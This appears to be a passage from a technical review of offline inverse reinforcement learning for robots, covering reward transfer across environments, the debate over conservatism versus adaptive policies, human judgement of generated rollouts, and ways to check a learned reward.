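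The loss from using the learned reward in a new environment provably has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other depends on components that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had 100 demonstrations and up to ten environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments. Lower is better. In the uneven sets, some environments were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

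| How the learner used the demonstrations | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, inverse learning | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a policy that copied the expert in the same environment. This contradicts the usual argument for learning rewards, that they generalise better than copied behaviour. In robot-arm tests that changed the targets but kept the robot's physics, the argument held for moderately distant targets, where policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 94 per cent of the time and cloning succeeded 56 per cent of the time.

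Villin and colleagues also used 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. Active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes that the expert couldn't solve. When walls blocked every goal, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward.

In these experiments, the learner knew each environment's dynamics and how randomly the expert acted, and the reward was a linear function. Villin and colleagues prove that similar guarantees hold when the assumptions about the expert are wrong, with an added error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. For a walking robot, the dynamics would have to be learned, and an offline user could not request more demonstrations. The result can still help in planning the recordings, because demonstrations with several different loads on the robot would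 give better evidence for a transferable reward than the same number with one load.

### The case against conservatism as a default

The penalties on unfamiliar behaviour make most sense when the robot won't learn any further after offline training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that many policies now keep improving after that stage. If conservative training gives a useful action a probability close to zero, the policy may rarely try it, so later experience won't reveal that it works.

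They propose training a policy that remembers what has happened since deployment, sometimes tries uncertain actions, and changes course when they fail. One way to do this is to maximise

E[ J_M(π) ], averaged over environments M that fit the data.

ARMOR, by contrast, considers the worst environment that fits the data. The policy here can also use everything it has observed so far to learn which of the possible environments it is in.

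Suppose a robot must cross ten gaps. A careful step earns 1 at each gap. A hop, which appears in none of the recordings, earns 2 every time in 40 per cent of the environments that fit the data and nothing in the rest. A policy that cannot learn should always step, for a total of 10, because hopping earns only 0.8 per gap on average. A policy with a memory can hop once and then keep whichever movement is better. It earns 20 with probability 0.4 and 9 with probability 0.6, an average of 13.4.

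Conservative value estimates are also meant to prevent overestimation. The 2025 paper *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, by Ni, Jain and colleagues, argues that long rollouts can do this instead, and proposes training with them. With γ at 0.99, almost all of an error in the final value reaches the start of a five-step rollout, but less than 1 per cent of it reaches the start of a 500-step one. With rollouts this long, the dynamics model must stay useful for hundreds of steps, and in inverse learning the reward network must score everything the model generates.

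The argument is stronger against conservative rewards than against conservative policies or values. A robot with a cautious policy can try a hop, receive a high reward if it works, and learn to hop more often. But if the learned reward gives every unfamiliar movement a low score, even a successful hop scores low, and more experience teaches the robot not to hop. A user who plans further training should therefore refit the reward first, or keep the caution in a separate penalty that can be reduced as new data arrive.

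Evidence for adaptive policies is still limited. Ni, Jain and colleagues report that most tests have used very simple decision problems or modified versions of existing tasks, and that standard benchmarks rarely measure improvement over several attempts. Their formulation also assumes recorded rewards, so it doesn't address rewards inferred from the data.

Conservatism has a good defense in settings where a failed attempt is dangerous. If a failed hop carries a penalty of 20, the average for trying it once falls from 13.4 to 1.4, which makes the careful step clearly better. Trying the hop is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than about 5.7. For a surgical robot or a car in traffic, a single failure can do more harm than any later improvement could make up for. Ni, Jain and colleagues accept that conservatism suits high-stakes uses and that even an adaptive policy may need some of it.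 They also note that some methods let the user adjust the degree of conservatism after training.

### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

When real trials are too dangerous, a person can judge trajectories generated by the model, and ReQueST (2020) learns from such judgements. In CLARE's least-squares form, this would mean replacing the label −1 on a generated sample with the person's score. A successful recovery could then get a high reward even though no expert demonstrated it.

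The method would also have to leave unjudged samples out of the loss or give them much less weight. Suppose the rollouts contain 100 similar recoveries, and the person has judged 20 of them and given each a score of 1. If the other 80 keep the label −1, the average label over all 100 is −0.6, and the network will still learn that such recoveries are bad.

CLARE produces 2.5 million five-step rollouts in each round. A person who judged one every ten seconds for eight hours would see 2,880 of them, or about 0.1 per cent, so it matters which ones they judge. The rollouts with the highest predicted rewards are the most likely to show a policy exploiting an error. Rollouts with low rewards but no fall may show good new behaviour. If the user trains several reward networks, the rollouts on which the networks disagree most are also worth judging.

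Human judgements don't correct the dynamics model. A person watching a false success in one of *PlayWorld*'s predicted videos would rightly call the outcome good, but the robot cannot produce it. A reward learned from these judgements would describe preferences more cleanly than CLARE's does, so it would need a separate penalty for model error. People may also miss small physical impossibilities, such as a weight-bearing foot that slides slightly.

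### Checking a learned reward

A user can measure how much the learned reward reflects model accuracy by correlating the reward with estimated model error on expert data. The same expert produced all of this data, so among movements of one kind, the reward shouldn't depend strongly on how well the model predicts them. CLARE's weights can create this dependence because they raise the rewards of well-predicted expert points and lower those of the rest. The test needs held-out recordings and an error estimate that wasn't used to set the weights, such as disagreement between networks. Repeating it on a second reward, trained with all the weights at zero, shows how much of the correlation the weights cause. Rare movements may still score differently under the second reward, because it also depends on how often the policy performs them.

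To test the reward on new behaviour, the user can remove every example of one good movement, such as recoveries to the left, and every example of one kind of fall from the training data. After training, the user repeatedly picks a random state from each group and records which has the higher reward. A useful reward should be higher for the good movement in far more than half of the pairs. A result near 50 per cent means that the reward is conservative on new states but does not distinguish good ones from bad. The test is most informative when the two groups look similar, because a network can easily separate an upright robot from one lying on the ground. The test also requires someone who can identify the good and bad examples without using the learned reward.

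The most demanding check is to train a new policy from scratch under changed conditions. This is necessary because a reward can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In Szot and colleagues' experiments, AIRL's reward worked well with familiar targets but usually failed with distant ones. For a walking robot, the user could change the body's weight or the floor's friction in a simulator and train on the reward alone, without behavioural cloning or a separate penalty. The user should then measure distance walked and falls, because a policy can score well on a reward that is wrong, and compare the results with those of a copied expert policy. If the new policy does worse than the copy, as it did when Villin and colleagues learned from one environment, there is no reason to transfer the reward.

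Someone without a simulator can retrain the policy in a second dynamics model fitted to different recordings of the same robot. If the new policy behaves very differently, the reward probably depends on errors in the first model. Similar behaviour is less informative, because two models trained on the same kind of data can share errors, and neither can predict how the robot will move on ice.
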